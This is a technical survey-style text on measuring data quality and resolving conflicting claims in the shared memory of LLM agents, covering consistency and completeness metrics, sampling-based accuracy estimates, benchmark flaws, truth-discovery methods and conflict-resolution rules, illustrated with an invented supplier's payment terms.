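| Timeliness of one entry | max{0, 1 − age ÷ expected lifetime} | 6 months old, expected to last 12: 0.5 |
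| Completeness | recorded values ÷ values that should exist | 940 of 1,000 suppliers have a payment term: 94% |
| Conciseness | distinct things ÷ names used for them | one company under two names: 0.5 |

Each measure can mislead a team that uses it alone. The original Norden store would score 100% for consistency, because naming drift hides its conflict. A conciseness measure would expose the duplicate names, but only after someone had recognised that they refer to the same company and the same relation.

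The timeliness score depends heavily on which date the formula uses. Suppose payment terms usually last a year. In September, the March triple scores 0.5, the June triple 0.75 and the August note about "flexible" terms 0.92. The note scores highest because a model wrote it most recently. If its age were measured from its oldest source, it would score 0.5. Many stores don't keep the dates this requires. *Luzzu* (2014), which describes a tool for assessing public datasets, reports that the datasets lacked the modification times needed to calculate timeliness. The expected lifetime is also a guess, and a supplier can change its terms the day after an agent records them.

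Measuring completeness requires a list of what the store should contain. For payment terms, the accounting system could supply a list of active suppliers. Completeness is a useful check on repairs because an agent could raise consistency to 100% by deleting every entry involved in a conflict, but the suppliers left without payment terms would lower the completeness score.

A low completeness score can be harmless, however. *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?* (2025) describes a dataset that used only 1.2% of the available classes and predicates (its schema completeness), although 99% of its entities had readable labels. A dataset that borrows a large vocabulary may need only a small part of it.

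### How a constraint checker works

A constraint checker is a program that searches a store for entries that break a stated rule. Developers can write such rules in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on triples. To apply the rule that each supplier has one standing payment term, a checker could work as follows:

1. It selects the payment_terms entries that are currently valid, leaving out any whose end date has passed.
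2. It converts the values to one format, so that "30 days" and "net 30" count as the same.
3. It groups the entries by supplier.
4. It reports every supplier with more than one value, together with the conflicting entries and their sources.

The second step matters because a contradiction requires two values that really differ. Zaveri's review gives the example of a flight from Paris that a dataset lists as going to both New York and London at the same time. A program can detect this contradiction only if it has a stated fact or a default rule that New York and London are different places. A checker that treats different spellings of the same value as different values will raise false alarms.

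The rule itself may also be wrong, as Peng and colleagues found with many of Wikidata's type constraints, so a team should look at a few alarms for each rule before treating the total as a count of errors.

### Measuring the degree of inconsistency

A yes-or-no test of consistency can't track decay, because it gives the same result for one conflict as for a thousand. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) compares several graded alternatives. The simplest counts the minimal conflicts. Another counts the fewest entries that someone would have to delete to make the store consistent. *Computing Inconsistency Measures Under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it as

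I = |D| − |D′|

where |D| is the number of entries in the store and |D′| is the number in its largest consistent part.

Suppose four documents give the supplier Norden's payment terms as 14, 30, 45 and 60 days. Each value conflicts with the other three, making six conflicts, but deleting three entries resolves them all. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) works through a similar case with four conflicting facts. If six suppliers had two different values each, there would also be six conflicts, but resolving them would take six deletions. The deletion count is a better guide to how widespread the problem is, because one badly recorded supplier can produce many conflicts.

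This measure is easy to calculate for a one-value rule. For each supplier, the program subtracts the count of the most common value from the total number of entries, then adds up the results. For other kinds of rule, finding the smallest set of deletions can take far longer.

The result shouldn't be used to decide which entries to delete. If agents copied the 30-day figure into five entries and recorded the 45-day figure once, the smallest repair deletes the 45-day figure, even if it is correct.

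### Estimating accuracy from a sample

None of these counts measures how many entries are true. A person has to check that by comparing entries with contracts, emails or other evidence outside the store. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) notes that verifying a single triple can take several minutes, so checking a large store in full is rarely practical.

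A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose someone checks 200 entries and finds 12 errors, or 6%. Another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true error rates that fit the sample. If p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of entries checked and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

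(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 200 entries, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. A store of 10,000 entries could therefore contain about 350 to 1,020 errors. The interval would be almost the same for a store of a million entries, because its width depends on the sample size.

Detecting a change takes many more checks. Suppose the true error rate rises from 6% to 9%, so that the store has half as many errors again. A team compares two separate samples and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Each sample then needs about

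(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,200 entries

At three minutes an entry, each check would take 60 hours. With samples of 200, the team would detect the rise only about one time in five and could easily conclude that the store was stable when the samples were too small to show the rise.

Larger changes can be detected with smaller samples. About 350 entries per sample would be enough to detect a rise from 6% to 12%, and Carlson and colleagues saw NELL's precision fall from 90% to 57% using only 100 facts from each period.

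A team can also save work by rechecking the same entries later. If 3% of them have changed from correct to wrong and none have changed the other way, rechecking about 260 entries gives the same 80% chance of detecting the rise in errors. This works well for stale facts, but it misses entries written since the first check, which need their own sample.

### Cheaper ways to sample

Checking several facts about the same entity together saves time, because someone who has opened Norden's contract can verify the payment terms, currency and address at once. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a common design that selects entities first, then checks up to a fixed number of facts about each. Entities with more facts have a proportionally higher chance of selection, which keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

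Facts about one supplier tend to be wrong together, for example because an agent read an old contract. If the correlation between these errors is 0.3, checking five facts for each of 40 suppliers gives about as much information as checking 91 facts chosen independently. A Wilson interval that treats the 200 checks as independent would be too narrow. The same problem arises if the sample includes many entries from one faulty consolidation run.

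Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a batch of entries is good enough to keep. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, which factories use to pass or reject batches of goods. For example, a team could check 100 new entries and accept the batch if no more than five are wrong. A batch with a 2% error rate would pass about 98% of the time, while one with a 10% error rate would pass only about 6% of the time. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can halve the number of checks compared with estimating the error rate. The method suits the output of a consolidation run because a developer can discard that output before any agent uses it.

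*KGEval* (2016) reduces the number of facts a person must check by using logical links between facts, so that a verdict on one can help settle others. But a wrong link would spread a wrong verdict, so the method depends on reliable rules for linking facts.

*LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) uses language models to reduce the human checking needed to estimate a knowledge graph's accuracy. Several models vote on whether each fact is true, and a program groups entities with similar average votes. People then check a sample from each group. If the votes are informative, facts within a group are about equally reliable, so a smaller sample is enough. Poor votes reduce the savings but don't bias the estimate, because people still decide which facts are correct. On real knowledge graphs, the method reduced checking effort by 11%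 to 54% compared with existing methods.

The models in that experiment voted using only what they had learned in training. That training may cover where a famous scientist was born, but it can't cover private facts such as Norden's payment terms. For these, a team could instead group entries by age, source or the number of times a model has rewritten them. Nobody has yet shown how much work this would save in an agent's memory.

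### Language models as checkers

Marchesin and colleagues tried the even cheaper option of letting a model do all the checking, and the resulting estimates differed from a graph's true accuracy by up to 45%.

Shami and colleagues tested several ways to improve models' verdicts on 13,530 facts from three datasets. They asked commercial models and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge the facts using a plain prompt, a more structured prompt, and documents from a web search. They also had several models vote. Search results helped only in some cases and took more resources to use. Voting did not consistently beat the best single model. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet stable or reliable enough for this work, though stronger models may do better.

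In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) told a model to ignore its own knowledge and judge each statement against retrieved text. This is closer to what checking an agent's private memory requires, because the text could be a contract or an invoice. They tested 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones. Of the statements the model confirmed, 88% were true (precision), but it confirmed only 44% of the true statements (recall). These figures imply that it also confirmed about 6% of the false statements.

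Half of the statements in that test were false, so the results would look different in a store where only 6% of entries are wrong. Out of 10,000 entries, the same checker would confirm 4,136 correct entries and 36 wrong ones. More than 99% of the confirmed entries would be right, so people could reasonably skip reviewing them. The remaining 5,828 entries would include 564 of the 600 errors, but more than 90% of these remaining entries would be correct.

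Such a checker could save people some work, but its output would be a poor measure of decay. If the true error rate rose from 6% to 9%, the share of entries it failed to confirm would rise only from 58.3% to 59.4%. A small change in the wording of the documents could change that share more.

High agreement with people doesn't solve this problem. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark for false statements by language models, includes an automatic fact check that agreed with human judgement 87.74% of the time. If a similar checker disagreed with people on 12% of the entries in a store, its mistakes would be twice as common as the errors it was supposed to measure. A team can correct for this by having people recheck some of the model's verdicts, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the quality of that sample.

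### Vocabulary indicators

Naming drift is cheaper to monitor than accuracy, because a program can count names without knowing which facts are true. A team could follow three figures over time:

- **New predicates per hundred writes:** how often agents invent a name for a relation.
- **Share of relations with a listed predicate:** how much of the store uses the agreed vocabulary.
- **Entities with several names:** how many split entities the store contains, such as Norden and Norden Ltd.

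Rajah's graphs of Wikipedia articles show how much the first figure can vary. Llama-3.3-70B produced about 76 distinct predicates per hundred relations when it chose its own, and gemma-4-31B produced about 11 when it had a list. A team whose rate jumped from 11 to 50 after switching models would have a clear reason to investigate. The rate should normally fall as a store grows, since agents have already named the most common relations. A steady rate of new names in an old store can also be a warning sign, unless the agents have taken on new kinds of work.

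The share of listed predicates is easy to inflate by accident. If a developer allows only listed names, the share becomes 100% whether or not the names fit the facts. It helps to read a sample of entries under the most common predicates and to count the facts that agents rejected because no listed name applied.

To calculate the third figure, a program has to guess which entries refer to the same thing. It might compare spellings, addresses or tax numbers and pass likely matches to a person to check. The count will miss pairs that share none of these. The count should exclude alternative names that an agent has recorded properly within a single entry, because they help a search find the right facts.

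Looking at a field's values can sometimes reveal meaning drift that counting names doesn't. *A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2019) describes a method that compares the distribution of values in a field with its past distribution. If invoice_due values had always been between 14 and 60 and an agent began to record numbers such as 3 or 12, it might have started storing the days remaining. New suppliers with shorter terms could cause a similar shift, so someone would have to read the entries to identify the cause.

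### Distance from a reference copy

Lam and colleagues propose a single number for how far a whole memory has drifted. A language model turns the memory M and a true reference K into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The drift is then

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where E is the embedding and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A δ of zero means that the embeddings match, and a higher number means that they are further apart.

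A deployed agent has no true reference, since if it had one, it could use that instead of its memory. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that K is an ideal and suggest using the raw log of episodes instead. But Norden's log doesn't show which payment period is the standing term, and it keeps every outdated fact. A memory that correctly retires old facts will diverge from the log, so δ can rise while the memory improves.

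Lam and colleagues also give a theorem about how regularly comparing memory with the log could limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates could reach Tε. Correcting the memory every N updates would limit the total to about Nε. With corrections every 20 updates, for example, the limit after 1,000 updates would be about 20ε instead of 1,000ε. But the theorem assumes that each correction brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth. It doesn't show that comparing memory with a log can do this, and Lam and colleagues don't test the idea.

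The measure can also miss a reversed fact. A crude embedding that only counts words shows how. Adding "not" after "may" in "Norden has agreed that we may pay its invoices within 45 days" reverses the meaning, but 12 of the new sentence's 13 words are unchanged, so δ is only 0.04. A paraphrase that shared no words with the original would have a δ of 1. Modern embeddings handle paraphrases far better, but they can still place a sentence close to its negation because both concern the same subject.

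Reducing the whole memory to one embedding makes the problem worse. Suppose that embedding is the average of 1,000 entry embeddings, each a vector of length 1, and the average has length 0.5. Even if one entry's embedding reversed direction, δ would rise from zero to at most about 0.000008. Harmless rewording across the store could easily raise it more.

The idea is more useful for single notes. A program could compare each note with the episodes it came from and flag the notes that have drifted furthest for a person to read. It should compare numbers, dates and negations separately, because these short details can reverse a decision without changing δ much. This check would flag the August note, because both of its sources specify a number of days and the note does not.

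### Why a consistent falsehood passes

Suppose a store gives Norden's payment term as 45 days, and the payment schedule and cash forecast agree. The entries are recent, use listed predicates and have no duplicates. If the true term is 30 days, the store is wrong but still gets perfect scores for consistency, timeliness and conciseness.

Adding more internal checks can't fix this. An internal check uses only the contents of the store, which would be identical if Norden really allowed 45 days, so it gives the same result whether the entry is true or false. Shami and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that test whether a fact fits the rest of a graph from methods that compare it with outside sources, and they conclude that the first kind can't assess the accuracy of the graph itself.

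Internal checks can still find many errors, since two contradictory entries can't both be right. But they miss any error that neither contradicts another entry nor breaks a rule, which is why NELL's "cloud layer" error could last for years.

For Norden, outside evidence could be the signed contract, a reply from the supplier or a record of which payments it accepted as on time. An email that an agent wrote from memory would not count, even if stored in another system, because it would repeat the same error. External checks are slower and depend on the quality of the source, so it makes sense to run internal checks after every write and compare a small random sample with outside evidence at regular intervals.

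### Errors in the benchmarks

The standard tests that developers often use to judge memory systems contain errors. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 errors in the 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) of LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of questions about long conversations. In one case, the expected answer was a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentioned only "this beauty" and the picture's caption described a red sports car. Another 24 questions attributed a remark to the wrong speaker.

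According to the audit, a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%. This assumes the judge rejects every correct answer that differs from a wrong reference answer, but the judge is often more lenient. For every question, Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer that stayed on topic but left out the specific details. GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's usual judge, accepted 62.81% of these answers. It did catch about 89% of errors such as a wrong name or date.

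This leniency matters for slow corruption because repeated summarizing tends to produce vague answers, like the August note about Norden. The leniency can also hide differences between systems. Suppose two systems answer 60% and 70% of questions correctly, and all their wrong answers are vague. If the judge accepted 62.81% of those wrong answers, the systems would score about 85% and 89%, a gap of less than four points instead of ten.

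LongMemEval-S, a common alternative, has a different weakness. Each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of conversation, which fits in the context window of most current models. Penfield Labs argues that the benchmark therefore tests how well a model uses its context more than how well it maintains a memory.

A benchmark that only tests question answering could miss decay even if its answer key were perfect. In a survey, Ding and colleagues examined 12 benchmarks for six abilities that a long-running agent needs, including handling stale information and recovering from a bad memory. Almost none of the benchmarks scored recovery, which they attribute to how the tests work. Checking an answer against a reference doesn't show whether the agent had permission to save a fact, whether a deletion reached every copy, or whether someone could undo a bad update. Tests that let agents act usually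 reset everything after each task, which removes the accumulated state that could have decayed.

Some newer benchmarks test maintenance. The survey cites one in which systems correctly updated the entries that depended on a changed one in only 3% of cases. But that benchmark doesn't check whether the agent also reversed actions it had taken because of the old entry.

Ding and colleagues propose a protocol that inspects the memory after events such as a restart, a conflicting update or a deletion request. They score required actions, such as recording a deletion, separately from failures, such as revealing a deleted value. In their pilot, an agent with no memory passed all 41 tests for leaks and similar failures but completed none of the 15 required actions. Without separate scoring, it would have ranked ahead of the Mem0 package, passing 77 of the 92 checks to Mem0's 73.

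Three stores that kept the full text of events completed seven of the 15 required actions, and Mem0 completed three. A simple program that applied the protocol's rules directly completed all 15. The comparison favours that program, because several tests require records, such as a list of undone actions, that ordinary text stores have no field for. The pilot also used only nine short sequences of events, each with a definite fault, so it can't show how a store changes over thousands of ordinary writes.

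## Choosing between conflicting claims

A conflict check can show that a store has two payment periods for Norden, but not which one is right. An employee could look up the contract, but that takes several minutes per entry, and a large store may have thousands of conflicts. Truth discovery is a faster alternative that compares claims from many sources and jointly estimates which claims are true and how reliable each source is. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reports successful applications in many fields. In an agent's memory, the sources could be agents, documents or tools.

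### Judging sources and claims together

A majority vote counts every source equally, while truth discovery gives more weight to reliable ones. Neither the reliability of the sources nor the truth of their claims is known at the start, and each is needed to judge the other. Truth discovery therefore usually starts with a guess about the sources, uses it to judge the claims, uses the result to judge the sources again, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

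One of the simplest versions is the one-coin form of a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. Each source has a single reliability r, the chance that any one of its claims is correct. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the other k − 1 possible values. Each round has two steps:

support(v) = product of r over the sources that claim v × product of (1 − r)/(k − 1) over the sources that claim another value

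belief(v) = support(v) ÷ total support for all k values

new r of a source = average belief in the values it claimed

The first two lines evaluate the claims, and the last evaluates the sources. In this invented example, four agents have recorded the payment terms of three suppliers. Each supplier's terms can only be 30 or 45 days.

| Supplier | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
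| Alder | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Birk | 45 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Norden | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |

Suppose every agent starts with a reliability of 0.8. For Alder, the support for 30 days is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 and the support for 45 days is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, so the belief in 30 days is 0.1024/(0.1024 + 0.0064), or 0.94. The belief in 45 days for Birk is also 0.94. The two Norden claims tie at 0.5. The new reliability of agents A and B is the average of the beliefs in their claims, (0.94 + 0.94 + 0.5)/3 = 0.79. C and D were each outvoted once, so their reliability falls to 0.5.

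The second round breaks the tie. The claims of C and D now have no weight, because a source that is right half the time between two values gives no information, and the belief in 30 days for Norden rises to 94%. The reliability of A and B also rises to 94%, while that of C and D drops to 35%. A third round would put the belief in 30 days above 99%. No new evidence has arrived since the start, so the increase comes only from the method's own earlier estimates.

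TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) uses the same alternation but scores a claim by the chance that at least one of its sources is right. If two sources are each 80% likely to be right, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. For Norden, both 30 and 45 days would start at 96%, which can't be correct if only one is true. TruthFinder lowers such scores with a dampening factor, partly because sources may not be independent.

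### Sources that copy

Agents A and B agree about every supplier in the table. This could be because both are very reliable or because one copied from the other. If B copied from A and the pair gets one vote, there is one vote for 30 days for Norden and two for 45, so the answer changes from 30 days to 45.

False reports spread through copying. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Copies of a false claim can easily outnumber the sources that checked it.

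Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that copying between sources can be detected by looking for shared mistakes. A fact has one true value and usually many false ones, so two independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same error. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each fact has ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources then share a false value for 0.4% of facts, while a source and its copier do so for about 16%. Copying makes a shared error about 40 times as likely, but a shared true value only 1.2 times as likely.

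In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about everyone. Two others copied from a third, with some changes, and together these three outvote the correct source on three of the five researchers. The method first estimated an 87% chance of copying between the correct source and another that agreed with it on three researchers. Once the method had classified the shared values as true, that estimate fell to 18%, while the estimates for the copied source and its two copiers stayed high. It then got four employers right. A fuller version that also estimated each source's accuracy got all five right, whereas TruthFinder accepted every value from the copied source.

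The example of five researchers is only an illustration, but copying between sources is common in practice. Detecting it takes a lot of computation because a program has to compare pairs of sources. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that existing detection methods could make truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower.

Comparisons of the classic methods have not produced a clear winner. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) applied several to stock and flight data that the researchers had expected to be fairly clean, but found many inconsistencies and some sources with quite low accuracy. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) compared 12 algorithms on real and synthetic data while varying features such as the number of conflicts. *VERA* (Ba, Berti-Équille and colleagues) concludes that no single method suits every case.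 *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) varied how many true answers the evaluation could use and showed that rankings can mislead when researchers know only a few.

### Sources that are right but out of date

These methods mostly treat a wrong claim as an error, but an agent may have read Norden's contract correctly in March and missed a later change. Rating that agent as unreliable would also reduce the weight given to its claims about facts that haven't changed. Two agents that independently read the same outdated contract will also share a false value, which can look like copying. Dong and colleagues recognise that an outdated value can be more common than other false values, and extend their model to allow for this.

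*Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) replaces the single reliability score with three: coverage (how much a source records), exactness (how often its values were ever true) and freshness (how soon it records a change). An agent that reads contracts might be exact but slow, while one that reads invoices learns of changes quickly but sometimes records a one-off arrangement.

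The same two claims can support different conclusions depending on their dates. For a rough calculation, suppose that a supplier changes its standing terms about once every two years, that the March contract was correct, and that one invoice in ten allows a one-off period. The chance that the terms have changed by June is about 12.5%. The invoice could show 45 days because the terms changed (0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125) or because it is an exception (0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875). The probability that 45 days is the standing term is therefore 0.1125/0.2, or 56%. It would be 8% if the agent had read the contract only a week before the invoice, and 75% if it had read it six months before. An unusually large order would make an exception more likely and lower all three probabilities.

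When a store receives new claims all day, its designers also have to decide how often to recalculate its sources' weights. The method in *Dynamic Source Weight Computation for Truth Inference* (Yang, Bai and Liu, 2019) keeps the old weights as long as the predicted error stays below a limit. This saves computation, but the old weights could become inaccurate if a source changes suddenly, such as when an agent switches to a new model.

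### Agents that share a model

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested this with 13 agents built on five small open models. Six ran on Llama 3.2, four ran on Qwen 2.5, and the other three each ran on a different model. Some agents answered directly, some took the most common answer from five attempts, some played a persona such as a sceptic, and two could retrieve text.

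On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one-coin Dawid–Skene scored 50.0%, while a majority vote of all 13 agents scored 62.4%. The six Llama agents were the weakest, with 43% to 49% correct, and the four Qwen agents scored 76% to 83%. The Llama agents often agreed with one another. Dawid–Skene treated this agreement as a sign of reliability and gave them more weight, which further raised the estimated probability that their answers were true. Its final answers matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time.

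The same method scored 99.2% with 13 simulated agents whose errors were independent, while majority vote scored 97.8%. The failure on MMLU therefore came from the shared errors rather than from a fault in the program.

Berti-Equille's remedy, BP-TD, divides each agent's vote by the size of its group. Suppose five agents record where a supplier has its head office. Three run on the same model and record Lyon, while the other two each run on a different model and record Lille. A plain vote favors Lyon 3 to 2. BP-TD counts each of the three related agents as one third of a vote, so Lyon gets one vote and Lille wins with two.

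BP-TD can then estimate each agent's reliability, as Dawid–Skene does. The table compares it with the other methods on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column shows the best single agent, chosen using the correct answers to half of the questions and tested on the other half.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | BP-TD, grouped by model | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.4% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
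| SciQ | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 80.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.9% | 90.5% |

BP-TD's gain over majority vote was statistically significant only on MMLU. The gain persisted on a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions but shrank to about three points. Almost all of the gain came from the weights, since a single weighted vote scored 71.7% on the smaller set. The later rounds were more useful for ranking the agents. BP-TD's ranking correlated with their true accuracy at +0.94, compared with −0.62 for Dawid–Skene, which ranked the weakest group first.

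If a store doesn't record which model each agent uses, BP-TD can group agents by how often they give the same answer. On MMLU, this recovered the five model families exactly. Grouping them by shared errors, the clue Dong and colleagues used, was much less reliable. When Berti-Equille added enough artificial agents with the same wrong answer to form a majority, that answer looked true, so the agents seemed to share no errors. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was then about 46%, compared with 86% when BP-TD was told that the added agents shared a model.

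### When discounting hurts

Discounting a group's votes also discounts them when the group is right. Berti-Equille repeated the test on 713 smaller combinations of the agents for each benchmark. On MMLU, grouping by model beat majority vote in 98% of the randomly chosen combinations where the largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent raised the accuracy of majority vote from 61% to 81%, while BP-TD stayed at about 71% because it counted the copies as one group.

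Without correct answers, neither of the two warning signs that Berti-Equille tried could show which case a team was in. With 20 labelled questions, however, choosing the agent that got the most right was more accurate than every aggregation method tested on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the chosen agent scored 80.5% on average.

This is encouraging for a team that can check 20 supplier terms against signed contracts. But every agent in the test answered nearly every question. Agents that write to a shared store usually see different documents, so the best agent may have no entry for the supplier in question. Agents built on different models can also share an error because they read the same wrong document, so a store would need to group claims by document as well as by model. The agents in the test all ran on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might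 repeat one another's errors less.

### Deciding one write at a time

Truth discovery looks at many claims together, but a shared store may have to decide what to do with a single new claim at once. The Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), which Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe, does this with a fixed formula and no language model. When a new claim contradicts an existing one, it scores both:

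score = (recency + evidence + trust) ÷ 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves after a set time, 24 hours by default. Evidence depends on the type of source, for example 0.9 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.3 for an agent's unsupported statement. Trust is the share of the agent's past claims in the same field that an outside check found correct, and starts at 0.5 for a new agent. CRT ignores the agent's stated confidence. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, CRT keeps both claims, with the old one active and the new one pending. Otherwise it keeps the higher-scoring claim active and archives the other. CRT also freezes an entry that keeps switching between values, so an agent can't get a claim accepted just by repeating it.

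The default settings would suit Norden poorly. The contract and the invoice are both documents, so if both agents are new, only recency separates them. The newer claim then wins once the recency scores differ by 0.15, which takes less than six hours. With a half-life of two years, the June invoice would lead the March contract by only about 0.03, and CRT would keep both. A team would therefore have to match the half-life to how often each kind of fact changes.

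Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with a rule that always accepts the latest write. They tested both on social media rumours, answers to questions drawn from several sources, and an artificial set of claims by multiple agents.

| Test | Rule | Conflicts decided | Correct when decided | Correct overall | Decisions that rejected a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | CRT | 74% | 18% | 13% | not measured |
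| Rumours | Latest write | 100% | 16% | 16% | not measured |
| Questions | CRT | 21% | 42% | 9% | 4% |
| Questions | Latest write | 89% | 38% | 34% | 12% |
| Artificial claims | CRT | 58% | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| Artificial claims | Latest write | 97% | 59% | 57% | 23% |

When CRT decided a conflict, it was right more often, but only the gain on the artificial claims was statistically significant. It rejected true claims significantly less often in both tests that could measure this. It also left many conflicts open, so its overall accuracy was lower in all three tests. This trade-off makes sense if a wrong overwrite does much more harm than a delay and someone has time to review the open cases, which on the questions were almost four in five conflicts.

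Withholding a decision does not remove the immediate risk either. The old claim stays active, so an agent that reads only active entries would still answer "30 days", with no sign that anyone disputes it. The pending claim helps only if the agent or a person sees it.

The question test provides little evidence about the full formula because the researchers set recency and trust to the same neutral value for every claim. On the rumours, the program that extracted evidence from short posts was too weak for any rule to do well. CRT produced identical results whenever it processed writes one after another, but the active claim could vary when several writes arrived at once. No data disappeared, though an auditor might not be able to reproduce the result.

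### Learning which sources to trust

Like CRT, *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) needs outside checks to build up its trust scores. It learns a separate score for each kind of question. In the study, a central model consulted six advisor models. After each question, the system recorded whether each advisor's answer was correct and updated its estimate of how reliable that advisor was on similar questions. An agent in a shared memory store might similarly be reliable on invoice amounts but not on standing payment terms.

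BaRe-Mem uses these estimates to make the central model pay less attention to unreliable advisors. It also decides whether to consult them at all. If the central model alone is right with probability κ, good advice raises this to ρ, and bad advice lowers it by δ, then consulting is worthwhile when the chance T that the best advisor is right satisfies

T ≥ δ ÷ (ρ + δ − κ)

For example, with κ = 0.7, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the best advisor has to be at least 50% likely to be right. If the central model were right 80% of the time on its own, the threshold would rise to 67%.

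To test this, the researchers replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent but wrong answers. On the harder group of benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% without advice. When it simply read the advice, its score fell from 69.8% with no answers replaced to 50.6% with all of them replaced. With BaRe-Mem, its score fell from 76.1% to 68.6%, and the share of questions on which it consulted the advisors fell from 90% to 21%. Checking about 170 answers, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough to give a clear improvement.

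The option to ignore all advice would rarely help with private facts, because a model can't know Norden's payment terms from its training. The equivalent for a memory store would be to look up the contract or ask someone. BaRe-Mem also changes the central model's attention weights, which a team can't do with a commercial model it reaches only through an interface.

### Whether models weigh sources themselves

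A simpler design would store the source beside each claim and let the model judge. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models do this, using nearly 670,000 trials. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. A sensible model should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one.

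The models barely favoured more reliable sites. For the same question and the same kind of claim, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources.

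Part of the problem was that the models did not use the information they had about sites' reliability. When the prompt told them to rate a site's reliability first, their ratings correlated with expert-based scores at 0.41. The size of their changes then correlated fairly well with their own ratings (0.46) but still only weakly with the sites' real reliability (0.09). Asking for a rating first is easy and could help an agent that has to compare a contract with an invoice.

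The result may overstate the problem for agent memory. A signed contract and a chat message differ more obviously than two news sites do, and Hu and Ramachandran found that adding a source and date to each entry helped models a great deal. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is also no longer current. But the newer models in the test did no better than the older ones, so current models may still have the problem.

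### Conflicts with no single answer

All these methods for combining claims assume that exactly one claim is true. Some facts, such as the names of a supplier's contacts, can have several correct values, and *MTruths* notes that most truth discovery work does not cover such facts. In other cases, each claim is true under conditions that the store has not recorded. If Norden allows 30 days for ordinary orders and 45 for large ones, no single period is correct, even if each agent's reliability is estimated perfectly.

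Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 conflicts between memories about invented people. In 193 cases, a preference depends on the context, such as who else is present. In 121, a habit keeps changing, like the sleep schedule of someone who alternates between deployments and time at home. In the other 227, sources disagree and the memory doesn't show which has authority. For example, one person's written insurance policy sets a rule for filing claims, but the person was also verbally promised an exception.

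Choosing the newest entry, the most common value or the preferred type of source hides these conflicts, because a fixed rule always gives an answer, whether or not the evidence supports it. Majority votes were also often close. In the context cases, the vote was tied 28% of the time, and the margin was no more than one entry in almost 72% of cases.

Because there is no single correct answer, the researchers had two models score responses out of 20 for noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable caution, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the memory. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models all averaged below 15, even when given every relevant entry. They were much better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it, and all five did worst at asking for the missing information. With changing habits, for example, they described the history accurately but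 still recommended a fixed routine.

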